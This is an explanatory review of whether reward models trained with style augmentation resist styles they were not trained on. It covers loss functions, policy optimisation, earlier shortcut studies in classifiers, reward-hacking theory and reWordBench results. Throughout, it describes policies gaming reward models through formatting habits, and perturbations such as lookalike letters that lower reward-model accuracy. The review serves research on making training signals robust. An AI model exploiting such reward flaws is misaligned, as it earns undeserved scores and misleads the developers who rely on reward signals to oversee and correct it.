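# Whether reward models trained on style variations stay robust to styles they were not trained on

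## What style augmentation does and what counts as an unseen style

A reward model is a neural network, usually an adapted language model, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number meant to predict how much people would prefer that response. Developers use reward models to train chatbots because a program can score far more responses than human raters can. The language model being trained is called the policy.

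Reward models tend to give high scores to long answers, bullet points, bold type or a confident tone, even where these add nothing. Developers often try to correct this with style augmentation, which adds training examples in which style varies while quality stays fixed, or in which the worse answer has the style the model favors. It is still unsettled whether the correction holds for styles that the added examples did not contain.

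### How a surface feature gains weight

The usual training data are preference pairs. Each holds a prompt x, a response y⁺ that a rater chose, and a response y⁻ that the rater rejected. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns two scores into a probability that the first response wins: σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) is the logistic function. Training then minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, which Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, write for a single pair as

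loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

The loss is 0.69 when the two responses have equal scores, 0.13 when the chosen response leads by two points, and 2.13 when it trails by two points. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the scores, adding the same constant to both leaves it unchanged. This matters later for testing.

Nothing in this formula refers to quality. Take a toy reward model whose score is some estimate of content plus a weight w whenever the response contains a bulleted or numbered list. A training step changes w only on pairs where one response has a list and the other does not. If the chosen one has it, w goes up; if the rejected one has it, w goes down. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, counted such pairs in a sample of 2,500 examples from Skywork, a widely used preference collection. Where only one response was structured,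 annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. A toy model with no other information would reach its lowest loss where σ(w) = 0.655, which gives w ≈ 0.64. Every list now earns 0.64 points, whatever it says. (In a real model other features explain part of those choices, so the bonus could come out smaller or larger.)

Fairly mild imbalances in preference data are enough to bias a reward model toward a style. In openly available preference data, raters picked the longer of two responses in 56–63% of cases, according to figures by Singhal and colleagues that Wang and colleagues cite, and reward models trained on such data give scores that correlate strongly with length. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) deliberately produced a bias toward lists. A reward model trained on a preference dataset without lists scored the version with a list higher in 51% of otherwise identical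 pairs. After they mixed in list-favouring pairs amounting to 0.7% of the data, the figure rose to 77.5%.

More data of the same kind does not necessarily help. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM* that if 80% of winning responses are longer than the losing ones, a model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens. They also show that when a surface feature is perfectly correlated with real quality, the data cannot reveal which of the two caused the preference. Telling them apart requires examples in which one is present without the other.

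### How the policy uses the score

In best-of-n selection, the simplest use of a reward model, the policy generates n responses to a prompt and the highest-scoring one becomes the output. This requires no training of the policy. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) used n = 64 in *reWordBench*, and in a second set-up they also fine-tuned the policy on the selected responses.

A larger n tests the reward model harder because rare habits are more likely to appear among the candidates. Suppose 2% of a policy's responses show some habit that earns an undeserved bonus. At least one candidate has the habit on about 8% of prompts when n = 4 and on about 73% when n = 64. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) also associates large n with rare spurious features.

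Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the policy itself. The standard objective is to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the model from which training started, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of π_ref. The coefficient β sets the strength of the KL penalty. For a fixed reward model, the optimal policy gives each response its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled. With β = 0.1, the value Zhang and colleagues used in one training set-up, the toy bonus of 0.64 would multiply the odds of a bulleted response over an equally good plain one by about 600. Actual training runs may not get near that optimum. Still, the KL penalty applies equally to drift towards bullets and drift towards better answers, so it slows the exploitation of a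 surface feature without specifically targeting it.

Many current training runs use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, 16 in the paper's runs. Each response gets an "advantage", its own score minus the group's average, and the update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose all 16 are equally good, but the reward model gives four of them an extra 0.4 points for their opening word. Those four get an advantage of +0.3 and the other twelve get −0.1, so the opening word becomes more common. Zhang and colleagues expect this kind of shift to be normal, since a policy can change its format much more easily than it can improve its content.

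### The main forms of augmentation

Take the prompt "Name two animal species that live in the ocean", an example from Wu and colleagues, with the response "Dolphin and shark."

**Rewrites that keep the original score.** A paraphrase, "Shark and dolphin.", goes into the training set with the score that raters gave the original. Wu and colleagues worked with numerical ratings s and a squared-error loss in place of Bradley-Terry, so for a response y and its rewrite y′ the loss is

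(r(x, y) − s)² + (r(x, y′) − s)²

With preference pairs, the equivalent is to rewrite the responses and leave the label as it was.

**Rewrites with a consistency penalty.** The same two responses can enter the loss differently:

(r(x, y) − s)² + α (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

The second term compares the two scores directly. Wu and colleagues set α = 10 in most of their experiments. At that setting, if the two scores are a distance g apart and lie equally far above and below s, the loss that repeats the rating is g²/2, and the loss with the penalty is 10.25g², about twenty times as much. The penalty depends only on the two scores, so a developer could add it to the Bradley-Terry loss as well.

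Style augmentation can use counterfactual pairs in which the plainer answer wins. Suppose "Dolphin and shark." beat "Dolphin and eagle." in the original data. The developer has a language model rewrite the losing answer as a bulleted list and keeps the preference label, so the plain correct answer now beats a well-formatted wrong one. Bharadwaj and colleagues built their training pairs this way, starting from pairs in which neither response had the style feature being added. The Bradley-Terry loss is unchanged, and every such pair pushes the toy weight w down.

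The effect of augmentation depends on how many counterfactual pairs are added. Among 1,000 pairs in which only one response has a list, the Skywork proportions would give 655 wins for the list and 345 for the plain answer, so 310 counterfactual pairs would even the count. With many more, the toy model begins to score lists lower, including lists that help the reader.

**Tie pairs.** Two responses get the label "equally good", for instance "Dolphin and shark." and the same words in bold. Srivastava and colleagues train on ties with a term that, for a score gap Δ, should read

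−½ [ log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ) ]

(The printed formula has an extra minus sign, which would drive the scores apart, but the accompanying text shows that the aim is Δ ≈ 0.) The term is smallest at Δ = 0. Near that point it is approximately a constant plus Δ²/8, which amounts to a consistency penalty with a small α. For wide gaps it grows only linearly, so it penalizes large disagreements less than the squared penalty does.

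Srivastava and colleagues also create tied pairs without rewriting anything, by placing two existing answers under a question that neither addresses. For example, if the question is "How do I reset my router?", a plain sentence about dolphins and a bulleted list about dolphins are equally useless, so their differences in style should not affect the score.

**Pairs built from answers to other prompts.** In the RRM paper, Liu and colleagues shuffle the dataset so that each prompt is also paired with responses written for other prompts. They label an on-topic response as better than an off-topic one, and two off-topic responses as a tie. For the prompt it answers, "Dolphin and shark." therefore beats a well-formatted pasta recipe. Even an on-topic response that lost its original comparison now beats off-topic responses that won theirs. The original winners have more bullets or bold type, so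 the new pairs work against the bonus for those features without anyone having to list them beforehand.

All methods that rewrite text depend on the rewrite not changing quality. Srivastava and colleagues warn that a paraphrase can accidentally change the content. Changing only the markup is safer. *SteerRM* (2026) describes making pairs by generating a Markdown response and deleting only the markup, then checking automatically for leftover formatting and manually inspecting 50 random pairs. These pairs are meant to isolate the effect of formatting on scores, but they could also be used for augmentation if labeled as ties. Features like jargon or vagueness can't be deleted as cleanly. To build test pairs for these, Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote each response to add the feature, rewrote it again to remove the feature, and compared the two rewrites. Any traces of the rewriting model should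 then appear in both.

### Three grades of "unseen"

A reward model might be trained to ignore bullet lists using augmentation examples with three to five bullets each. A claim that it is now robust to unseen styles could mean several things, each of which needs different evidence.

The weakest claim concerns a *change of degree*, such as twenty bullets where training had five, or bullets nested inside bullets. The training examples already covered the feature, so the model only has to extend what it learned.

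A stronger claim is that training on bullets also makes the model robust to other layout devices, such as headings or tables. These share line breaks, markup characters and a general look of organisation with bullets. If the network represents all these devices through one internal feature for "formatted text", training on bullets may also reduce the bonus for headings, but if it represents them separately, that bonus can remain unchanged. The training data alone does not show which is the case.

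The strongest claim concerns *an unrelated habit*, such as opening every reply with the same word. In the toy model, training on pairs that differ only in their bullets never changes the weight on the opening word. Baldo and colleagues raise a further difficulty about replies that begin with "Okay", a habit they observed in policy training. One such reply is harmless, and the trouble starts when most replies do it. A reward model that scores each response on its own has no information about how common the habit has become, and a careful human rater judging a single pair would have no reason to object either.

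Seen and unseen styles are not fully separate, largely because headings, caveats and flattery all make a response longer. A reward model whose scores no longer depend on length may therefore appear robust to headings when it is only robust to the length they add. Correcting some biases can also make others worse. Zhang and colleagues report that OffsetBias, a public reward model fine-tuned on data meant to correct several other biases, had a stronger bias towards lists than the model it came from.

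### Three kinds of test

A two-sided test applies the same change to the better and the worse response and checks whether the better one still scores higher. Wu and colleagues chose this design because few changes preserve quality exactly. For example, wrapping an answer in rows of quotation marks arguably makes it worse, so a lower score would be fair. But if both answers get the quotation marks, their ranking should stay the same.

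The design cannot detect a bonus that a style adds equally to every response. If a style adds w to both scores in a pair, then (r⁺ + w) − (r⁻ + w) = r⁺ − r⁻, and the ranking holds however large w is. Wu and colleagues found changes that left ranking accuracy mostly intact but moved the scores drastically, and they suggest that this could destabilise reinforcement learning. The candidates in a best-of-n draw or a GRPO group do not all share the same style, so the bonus can change how they rank.

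A one-sided test changes only one response, usually the worse one, and checks whether it now scores higher than the other. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about Schrödinger's cat. A public reward model scored a correct one-sentence answer at 4.48, only slightly higher than the 4.47 it gave a version with one wrong word, "entanglement" instead of "superposition". When the wrong answer also gained a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, its score rose to 4.66, above that of the correct answer.

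Their benchmark does this systematically by including a short version, a detailed plain-text version and a detailed Markdown version of every correct and incorrect response, which gives nine pairings. "Normal" accuracy covers the three pairings with matching styles, "Hard" accuracy covers the three in which the incorrect response has the richer style, and "Easy" accuracy covers the three in which the correct response does. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on the Skywork data and measured 70.6% on Normal but 42.4% on Hard, which is below the 50% expected from chance.

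A reward model that has learned to punish rich formatting will easily pass a one-sided test in which only the worse answer has that formatting. Wang and colleagues later retrained their model on reweighted data, which raised Hard accuracy to 56.6% but lowered Easy accuracy from 87.6% to 73.6%, a drop that the Hard figure alone would not show. It therefore helps to put the style on each side in turn, or to compare a response directly with a styled copy of itself. For the comparison with a styled copy, Zhang and colleagues treat a win rate near 50% as ideal. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead use the rate at which people choose the styled copy, which seems the better standard when a list makes an answer easier to read.

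Both kinds of test use a list of changes written in advance. Adaptive search instead uses the reward model's own scores to look for bad responses that score well. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses this method and then trains on the failures. A model can pass every item on a fixed list and still fail under adaptive search, because the search may find a feature that nobody thought to include. Wu and colleagues, who designed all their changes by hand, expect that learned and targeted ones would do more damage. A search that finds no failures is weaker evidence of robustness than it may appear, because the result depends at least as much on the attack as on the reward model. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* reports that existing methods for attacking text classifiers usually fail against reward models, partly because they were designed for older, weaker models.

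Policy training is an adaptive search for outputs that the reward model scores highly, and the KL penalty limits how far that search can go. Style augmentation therefore raises two separate questions. The first is whether a reward model trained to ignore one set of styles also ignores styles outside that set. The second is whether optimizing a policy against that model finds the stylistic features that augmentation failed to cover. Even if the reward model transfers well to a fixed list of unseen styles, the policy can still exploit a single rewarded feature that the list omitted. Poor transfer does not always produce a bad policy, because the remaining bonus for a style may be too small, or the style too rare in the starting model, for training to amplify it before the run ends.

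## What theory and earlier classifier studies predict

A reward model trained through augmentation to ignore one style must still predict the same preferences from the remaining signals, some of which are other styles. A short calculation shows how much weight could shift to those other styles. Earlier work on text and image classifiers gives some evidence on whether this shift happens in trained networks.

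### A linear example

Suppose the true quality q of a response has variance 1, and the reward model receives three signals: one for content, one for bullets and one for headings. Each signal equals q plus its own independent noise of variance 1. Bullets and headings carry some information about quality, since better responses tend to have more of both. The reward model is the weighted sum of the signals that predicts q with the least mean squared error.

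With k signals of this kind, the best weight on each is 1/(k + 1), so three signals get 1/4 each. If augmentation forces the weight on bullets to zero, for example through a very strong consistency penalty on pairs that differ only in bullets, training refits the other two weights to 1/3 each. The weight on headings therefore rises by a third, even though the augmentation examples never varied headings.

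A policy trained against this score with a KL penalty of β = 0.1 can add headings without improving the answer, which raises the noise part of the heading signal and leaves q unchanged. If the noise is normally distributed and has weight w, the optimal policy shifts the mean of the noise by w/β and doesn't change its spread. Surplus headings therefore rise by 2.5 standard deviations without augmentation and by 3.3 with it. About one in 160 of the starting policy's responses reach the 2.5 level, and about one in 2,300 reach the 3.3 level.

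The score gained through style is the sum of the squared style weights divided by β, which is 2 × (1/16)/0.1 = 1.25 before augmentation and (1/9)/0.1 = 1.11 after it. Removing one of the two styles therefore reduces this undeserved gain by only 11%.

| | Weight on content | Weight on bullets | Weight on headings | Shift in headings | Score gained through style | Squared error in predicting q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
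| No augmentation | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Bullets suppressed, separate features | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 3.3 | 1.11 | 0.33 |
| Bullets suppressed, one shared feature | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The last row shows the opposite case, where bullets and headings share one internal feature, so suppressing bullets suppresses headings too. The policy then gains no reward from adding either one, but the reward model predicts quality less well on ordinary data because it no longer uses two informative signals.

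Two styles that occur together in the training data can be the best case for transfer if the network represents them with a shared feature, or the worst if it gives them separate weights. Suppose bullets and headings have separate weights, but their noise has a correlation of 0.8 because the same writers use both. Headings then start with a weight of only 0.18, since they mostly repeat what bullets already indicate. Once augmentation suppresses bullets, the weight on headings rises to 0.33.

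The example assumes a linear score, direct ratings of quality, equally noisy signals, and a policy that reaches its optimum and can change style more easily than content. Some of these assumptions strongly affect the results. If the content signal is much cleaner, with a noise variance of 0.1, the style weights are about 0.08 before and after suppression, and the score gained through style falls from 0.12 to 0.07. With ten equally informative styles instead of two, that score starts at 0.69, and suppressing nine of them raises it to 1.11 because the reward model puts so much weight on the remaining style.

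The choice of loss also matters. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) analyzes a linear classifier trained with a logistic loss like the Bradley-Terry loss. The inputs contain one "core" feature that should decide the label and several shortcuts, all independent of one another given the label. Each feature's contribution is then the log-odds that it agrees with the label, so covering one shortcut doesn't change the contributions of the others. In the toy reward model, the list bonus would stay at 0.64 however many other styles the developer covered. If two styles each had that bonus, covering one would halve the maximum total style bonus, from 1.28 to 0.64.

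This result is considerably better than the one in the squared-error example, although a style not covered in training still earns as much reward as before. It also depends on the independence assumption. In real responses, headings and length are correlated, so training a reward model not to use length can push it to rely more on headings, under either loss.

### Counterfactual data in text classification

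Researchers in text classification tried a related remedy several years earlier. They mostly studied natural language inference, in which a classifier decides whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. Classifiers did well on the standard benchmarks partly by using shortcuts. For instance, a hypothesis containing "not" or "never" usually contradicted the premise. Kaushik and colleagues therefore asked crowdworkers to make the smallest edits to existing examples that would change the correct label, hoping that a classifier trained on both versions would learn which words mattered.

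*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) compared three training sets: 8,300 examples that included these edits, 8,300 ordinary examples, and the 1,700 originals that the crowdworkers had edited. The test set was MNLI, a dataset for the same task drawn from more varied sources. Training on the set with edits gave better results than training on the 1,700 originals alone, but training on the 8,300 ordinary examples worked just as well. The set with edits was also less varied, with 42,500 distinct four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set.

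In one test, Huang and colleagues appended the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which adds a negation without changing the right answer. Classifiers trained with the edits did worse on this test than those trained on only the 1,700 originals. The researchers suspect that the edits had strengthened the link between negation and contradiction, a shortcut that this kind of data was supposed to weaken.

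Joshi and He (2021) offer an explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Suppose a crowdworker flips a label by changing "The two children are eating" to "The two children are drinking". Only the verb differs, so a classifier trained on both versions learns to rely on the verb alone. The number "two" seems irrelevant because it appears under both labels, even though changing it to "three" would also have flipped the label.

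They make this precise with a linear model that has robust features, whose relation to the label never changes, and spurious features, whose relation to the label can change at test time. If the edits move every robust feature to where it would be under the opposite label and leave the spurious features alone, least-squares training recovers exactly the classifier that ignores the spurious features. The editors don't need to know what the spurious features are. But if the edits move only some of the robust features, the unedited ones become indistinguishable from spurious ones.

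Augmentation can then make a classifier worse. Joshi and He prove that when all variances equal 1 and the robust and spurious signals are equally strong, the augmented classifier has a larger error than an unaugmented one whenever the edited features carry less than about 77% of the robust signal, measured as squared length. Error here means the distance from the ideal classifier's predictions on test data where the spurious features carry no information.

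They then sorted real edits by type and trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on one type at a time. Each training set had 1,400 examples, half originals and half edits. The table shows percent accuracy on each type of edit, averaged over five runs, with standard deviations of up to about five points.

| Training data | Tested on word swaps | Tested on insertions | Tested on phrase replacements | Tested on negation |
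|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 69.3 |
| Word swaps | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 66.0 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 55.0 |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 66.8 |

Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions but lowered it by 14 points on negation. Training on phrase replacements transferred better, probably because that category is broad and includes most word swaps. Transfer was also better on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, where the edits made up only about 7% of the training data. Training on word swaps there raised accuracy on every other type of edit, for example from 61.0% to 70.8% on changes of quantity. Training on negation edits, however, slightly lowered accuracy on word swaps and phrase replacements.

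The variety of edits seems to have mattered more than their number. Joshi and He found that accuracy on MNLI rose when they included more types of edit while keeping the training set at 1,400 examples. If they instead added more edits of the existing types, the advantage over ordinary data disappeared beyond about 2,000 examples. They also confirmed the problem with negation. Accuracy on the "false is not true" test was 49.6% after training with edited data and 57.5% after training without it, and in the edited data an even larger share of the hypotheses with a negation were contradictions.

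These experiments resemble style augmentation only in part, because the crowdworkers' edits changed the correct label. The closest equivalent for a reward model would be training on pairs that differ in one aspect of quality, such as factual accuracy, with the risk that the model stops giving credit for completeness. But the finding that the classifiers learned mostly about the features the edits changed also applies to style augmentation. Edits also introduce their own regularities, which a model can learn as new shortcuts.

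### Several shortcuts in images

Image classification offers a closer parallel, because the usual remedy there is to change the shortcut in training examples while keeping the label. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to tell urban cars from country cars in photographs with two shortcuts, the background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Each shortcut matched the type of car in 95% of the training images. A standard classifier reached 97.6% accuracy on images where the shortcuts matched as often as in training. Its accuracy fell by 15 points when only the background didn't match, by 11 when only the object didn't, and by 69 when neither did.

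Correcting for one shortcut often made the other worse. Li and colleagues tested Group DRO, a training method that gives extra weight to whichever labelled group of images has the highest loss. When they labelled only the background, the accuracy drop caused by an unusual object grew from 11 points to 27. When they labelled only the object, the drop caused by an unusual background grew from 15 points to 31.

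The methods most like style augmentation, which edit the shortcut directly, did much less damage. One of them almost entirely removed the effect of the object, while the drop in accuracy from an unusual background rose only from 15.3 to 16.0 points. When both object and background were unusual, the drop shrank from 69 points to 19. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in a thousand categories, Li and colleagues found that classifiers took a watermark as a sign of the category "carton". Augmenting texture or background increased the watermark's effect on carton accuracy from 30 points to 36. This is weak evidence that reducing one shortcut strengthens another, because ImageNet has only 50 validation images per category and six points is three images.

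Li and colleagues addressed this by using augmentations for all the known shortcuts, with a separate final layer for each kind of augmentation and another layer to choose among them. This cut the three drops on the car images to between 2 and 6 points. The method requires a complete list of the shortcuts, and Li and colleagues note that removing unknown ones is impossible in theory without further assumptions.

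Alavi's linear model explains how one correction can help overall but cause errors on particular examples. Suppose a core feature agrees with the label 80% of the time and three shortcuts agree 95%, 88% and 60% of the time. Their log-odds are 1.39, 2.94, 1.99 and 0.41. If only the 88% shortcut points to the wrong label, the total is 1.39 + 2.94 − 1.99 + 0.41, or about 2.7, and the classifier gets the example right. A correction that covers the 95% shortcut removes the 2.94 that had outweighed the misleading shortcut, so the total falls to about −0.2 and the classifier gets the example wrong.

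Meanwhile the worst case, in which every uncovered shortcut misleads, improves from −4.0 to −1.0. Covering the 88% shortcut as well raises it to +1.0, so every combination gives the right answer even though the 60% shortcut keeps its full weight. Alavi proves that in this model the worst case never gets worse as coverage grows, and that a developer can stop covering shortcuts once the core feature outweighs all the uncovered ones combined.

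For a reward model, this means that partial augmentation could reduce the largest error a policy can exploit, but also make the model misscore some answers in uncovered styles that it used to score correctly. Whether the remaining error is small enough depends on how strong the content signal is relative to the signals from all uncovered styles, which nobody has fully listed.

Alavi also tested deep networks. He added eight artificial marks to photographs of cats and dogs, trained a network from scratch, and covered four of the marks. On images where only uncovered marks were misleading, accuracy was 42 points lower than with no coverage. He concludes that robustness does not transfer to uncovered shortcuts. That is fair for unrelated marks, which correspond to the "unrelated habit" grade of unseen style, but the experiment is little evidence about whether training on bullets helps with headings.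 The effect was far smaller in a pretrained network, which is also what reward models start from. On composite photographs of birds, covering one of two shortcuts lowered that network's accuracy by 4 to 6 points when the other was misleading. The paper is a single-author preprint, and AI tools drafted its proofs, though simulations agree closely with the theory.

Standard evaluations would miss most of this because they mainly check for known shortcuts, as the 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out.

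### When the rewrites fall short

In the cases so far, the training data fully covered the style it was meant to cover. Automatic rewriting may not achieve even that. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) explains why, using product reviews as an example. The classifier should predict whether a review is helpful and ignore whether the reviewer liked the product. Nine in ten reviewers are straightforward, so their tone matches their opinion. The rest are sarcastic and write in a positive tone when they dislike a product and in a neutral tone when they like it.

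Suppose a system rewrites a helpful review that has a positive tone. It picks the most likely explanation, that a straightforward reviewer liked the product, and writes what this person would have written after disliking it, in a negative tone. A classifier trained on such rewrites learns to treat positive and negative tones alike. But the reviewer might have been sarcastic, and would have used a neutral tone had they liked the product. No rewrite has a neutral tone, so the classifier's output for neutral reviews can be anything. Mouli and colleagues prove that rewriting from only the most likely explanation never imposes more invariance than intended and in general imposes less. Their solution is to generate rewrites for all the likely explanations.

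The same thing could easily happen with style. A language model told to make an answer less confident will probably add its usual hedges. A reward model trained on the result may learn to ignore those hedges but still penalise a blunt "I don't know". The developer would have included "confidence" as a training style, but the training data would still lack many of the ways people express confidence or doubt.

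Rewrites can also change the content by accident. Alavi simulated this with the bird photographs by swapping in a bird of the other class while keeping the old label. With only the background covered, 5% bad edits cut accuracy on the worst group from 93.4% to 63.4%. Covering the second shortcut as well made the network more tolerant of bad edits. Adding a consistency penalty made it less tolerant. With 10% bad edits, worst-group accuracy was 85.9% with the penalty and 96.9% without it. On a bad edit, the penalty trains the network to give the same output for different content, so the heavy consistency penalties that some reward-model developers use probably need cleaner rewrites than plain relabelling does.

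### Rewards that are safe to optimise

Suppose augmentation worked very well and left only small errors in the reward model. It would be useful to know how small they must be before no amount of policy training can do harm. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a strict definition. Let J₁(π) be the average true reward of a policy π, and J₂(π) its average reward under a proxy such as a reward model. The two rewards are *hackable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains π and π′ with

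J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In words, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable.

Their main theorem concerns policies that choose each action with some probability. It applies when the set of allowed policies contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every small adjustment of its probabilities. In that case, an unhackable proxy must rank all the allowed policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards gives every allowed policy the same value.

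This is much more demanding than ranking individual responses correctly. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with true qualities of 2, 1 and 0, and a reward model scores them 2, 1.5 and 0, which ranks every pair correctly. A policy that gives the best response 60% of the time and the worst 40% of the time has a higher average true quality than a policy that always gives the middle one (1.2 against 1), but a lower average reward model score (1.2 against 1.5). Training against the reward model could therefore move from the better policy to the worse one. With a single prompt, the reward model is safe in this sense only if its score equals true quality multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant.

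Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still applies even among good policies, meaning all those whose reward is within some fixed distance of the best achievable. They show the same for the set of all nearly deterministic policies. The theorem would also apply to all policies within a given KL divergence of a starting model that gives every response some probability, because that set contains the starting model and every small adjustment of it.

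If the set of policies is finite, however, and at least two of them behave differently, every true reward has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it. In the example above, the flawed scores do no damage if the only options are always giving the best, the middle or the worst response. The theorem guarantees that such a proxy exists, but gives no reason to think that training on preference data will find it.

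Infinite policy sets that contain no open set fall between these two cases. Skalse and colleagues give one example that allows an unhackable simplification of the true reward and another in which the same simplification fails, and they leave the general question open. Language models are probably in this middle category. A network has billions of parameters, but the number of possible partial responses is vastly larger, so the network can express only a thin slice of all possible policies. The impossibility result therefore does not strictly cover language models, and no positive result covers them either.

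The definition also ignores the size of errors. A reward model with a leftover list bonus of 0.01 counts as hackable, just as one with a bonus of 0.64 does. It also counts as hackable if the only pair of policies it misranks is one that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict, writing that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". They still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and they advise limiting either the set of policies or the amount of optimisation. Style augmentation, even with retraining on discovered exploits, can make the errors smaller or harder to reach, but an approximate reward model will still be hackable under this definition.

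### A guarantee from representation learning

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) offer a more hopeful result in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*. They propose to recover the hidden factors behind a response, discard the spurious ones, and train the reward model on the rest. They say augmentation methods such as Crome, which Srivastava and colleagues base on a causal model, are often effective but may lack formal guarantees. They provide two versions of their own guarantees.

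One version requires a measured proxy S for the bias, such as response length or the presence of a phrase. The theory assumes that hidden factors generate the text through an invertible function, so they can be recovered from the text. It also assumes that S affects the spurious factors strongly enough that any event depending on them changes in probability between at least two values of S. Under these conditions, a model that matches the data distribution recovers all factors statistically independent of S, up to an invertible transformation.

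This method removes only biases that somebody has thought to measure. If S is length, a preference for emojis that is unrelated to length counts as unbiased and remains. The method can also remove too much, because it treats every factor that varies with S as spurious. Thorough answers tend to be longer, so the preference for thoroughness would be removed along with the preference for padding.

The other version needs no stand-in and is closer to what robustness to unseen styles would require. It uses several human raters, each of whom responds to a subset of the hidden factors, and recovers the factors they all share. If one rater responds to factors 1 to 4 and another to factors 3 to 5, the shared factors are 3 and 4. The shared factors are the unbiased ones only if every rater responds to all the unbiased factors and no spurious factor influences every rater. Each rater's reward must also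 be a linear function of the factors. The factors and the raters' weights must also vary enough, which for n hidden factors includes having n linearly independent sets of weights.

Real preference data probably fail several of these conditions. The one least likely to hold is that no bias is shared by all raters. If nearly everyone slightly prefers longer or better-formatted answers, then length and formatting are shared factors, and Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a spurious factor everyone uses cannot be distinguished from a genuine one. The pooled figures for length and lists are consistent with either a mild preference among raters in general or a strong preference among some and none among others. Only data that identify the raters could distinguish these two cases, so datasets with anonymous votes or a single AI judge cannot settle the question.

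The requirement that every rater respond to every aspect of quality is also unrealistic. A rater who cannot read code will not respond to a bug in it, so code correctness is no longer one of the shared factors.

The experiments test only the version with a measured stand-in. On artificial data, the recovered factors and the true ones predicted each other with an average R² of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect. For text, Ng and colleagues inserted "Yes, you are right." so that it usually accompanied the preferred answer in training, then varied how often it did so at test time. Their method's worst-case accuracy was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model on the same small language model, BERT, and 54% for one with an invariance penalty. In a similar test with shoe reviews, the figures were 60%, 31% and 34%. The method removed much of the damage from a known bias, but the reward model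 was still fairly weak, since random scoring gets about 49% on both tests. Ng and colleagues did not train a policy against the resulting reward model.

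## Training on one kind of rewrite and testing on others

In the most direct test of transfer in reward models, Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase. They then tested it on reWordBench, a benchmark with 28 kinds of change, only one of which was paraphrase. On average, the model also became more robust to the other 27. How far this result applies to unseen styles depends on what those 27 changes were.

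### The paraphrase experiment

Wu and colleagues built reWordBench by applying 28 transformations to RewardBench, a benchmark in which each item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one. A reward model gets an item right if it scores the better response higher. None of the transformations should change which response is better.

Nine of the 27 rewrites follow fixed templates, such as putting spaces around punctuation marks, appending a random Twitter handle, or appending "and false is not true" several times (the phrase Huang and colleagues used to test text classifiers). Ten imitate natural noise, including typos and lookalike letters from other alphabets. The last nine apply only to code, mathematics or safety items. A few of the 27 are similar to paraphrasing, such as translating a text into Spanish and back.

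Some of these changes greatly reduce the accuracy of public reward models. For example, replacing some letters with lookalikes lowered Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B's ranking accuracy on the relevant items from 90% to 59%, although a human reader would see no difference. Adding a Twitter handle lowered the same model's accuracy by only about two points.

Wu and colleagues trained and compared three reward models of their own, each starting from a Llama 3 model that already followed instructions. They used HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated responses from open-ended conversations, and had a larger Llama 3 model paraphrase each response. The standard reward model was trained on only the original responses. The augmented one was also trained on the paraphrases, each with its original's rating. The regularized one used the consistency penalty with α = 10.

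The table gives their results in percent accuracy, with the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Items | Reward model | Accuracy on original items | Accuracy on transformed items | Loss under paraphrase | Loss under other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Standard | 93.6 | 78.3 | 5.0 | 15.9 |
| | Augmented | 93.0 | 80.8 | 3.1 | 12.7 |
| | Regularized | 90.5 | 82.6 | 1.4 | 8.3 |
| Chat Hard | Standard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 6.6 | 17.1 |
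| | Augmented | 67.5 | 54.6 | 6.8 | 13.3 |
| | Regularized | 66.4 | 57.7 | 6.4 | 8.9 |
| Safety | Standard | 84.6 | 75.3 | 11.8 | 9.1 |
| | Augmented | 79.8 | 72.6 | 2.4 | 7.4 |
| | Regularized | 78.9 | 73.1 | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | Standard | 86.6 | 65.9 | 4.9 | 21.9 |
| | Augmented | 85.2 | 67.0 | 4.9 | 19.3 |
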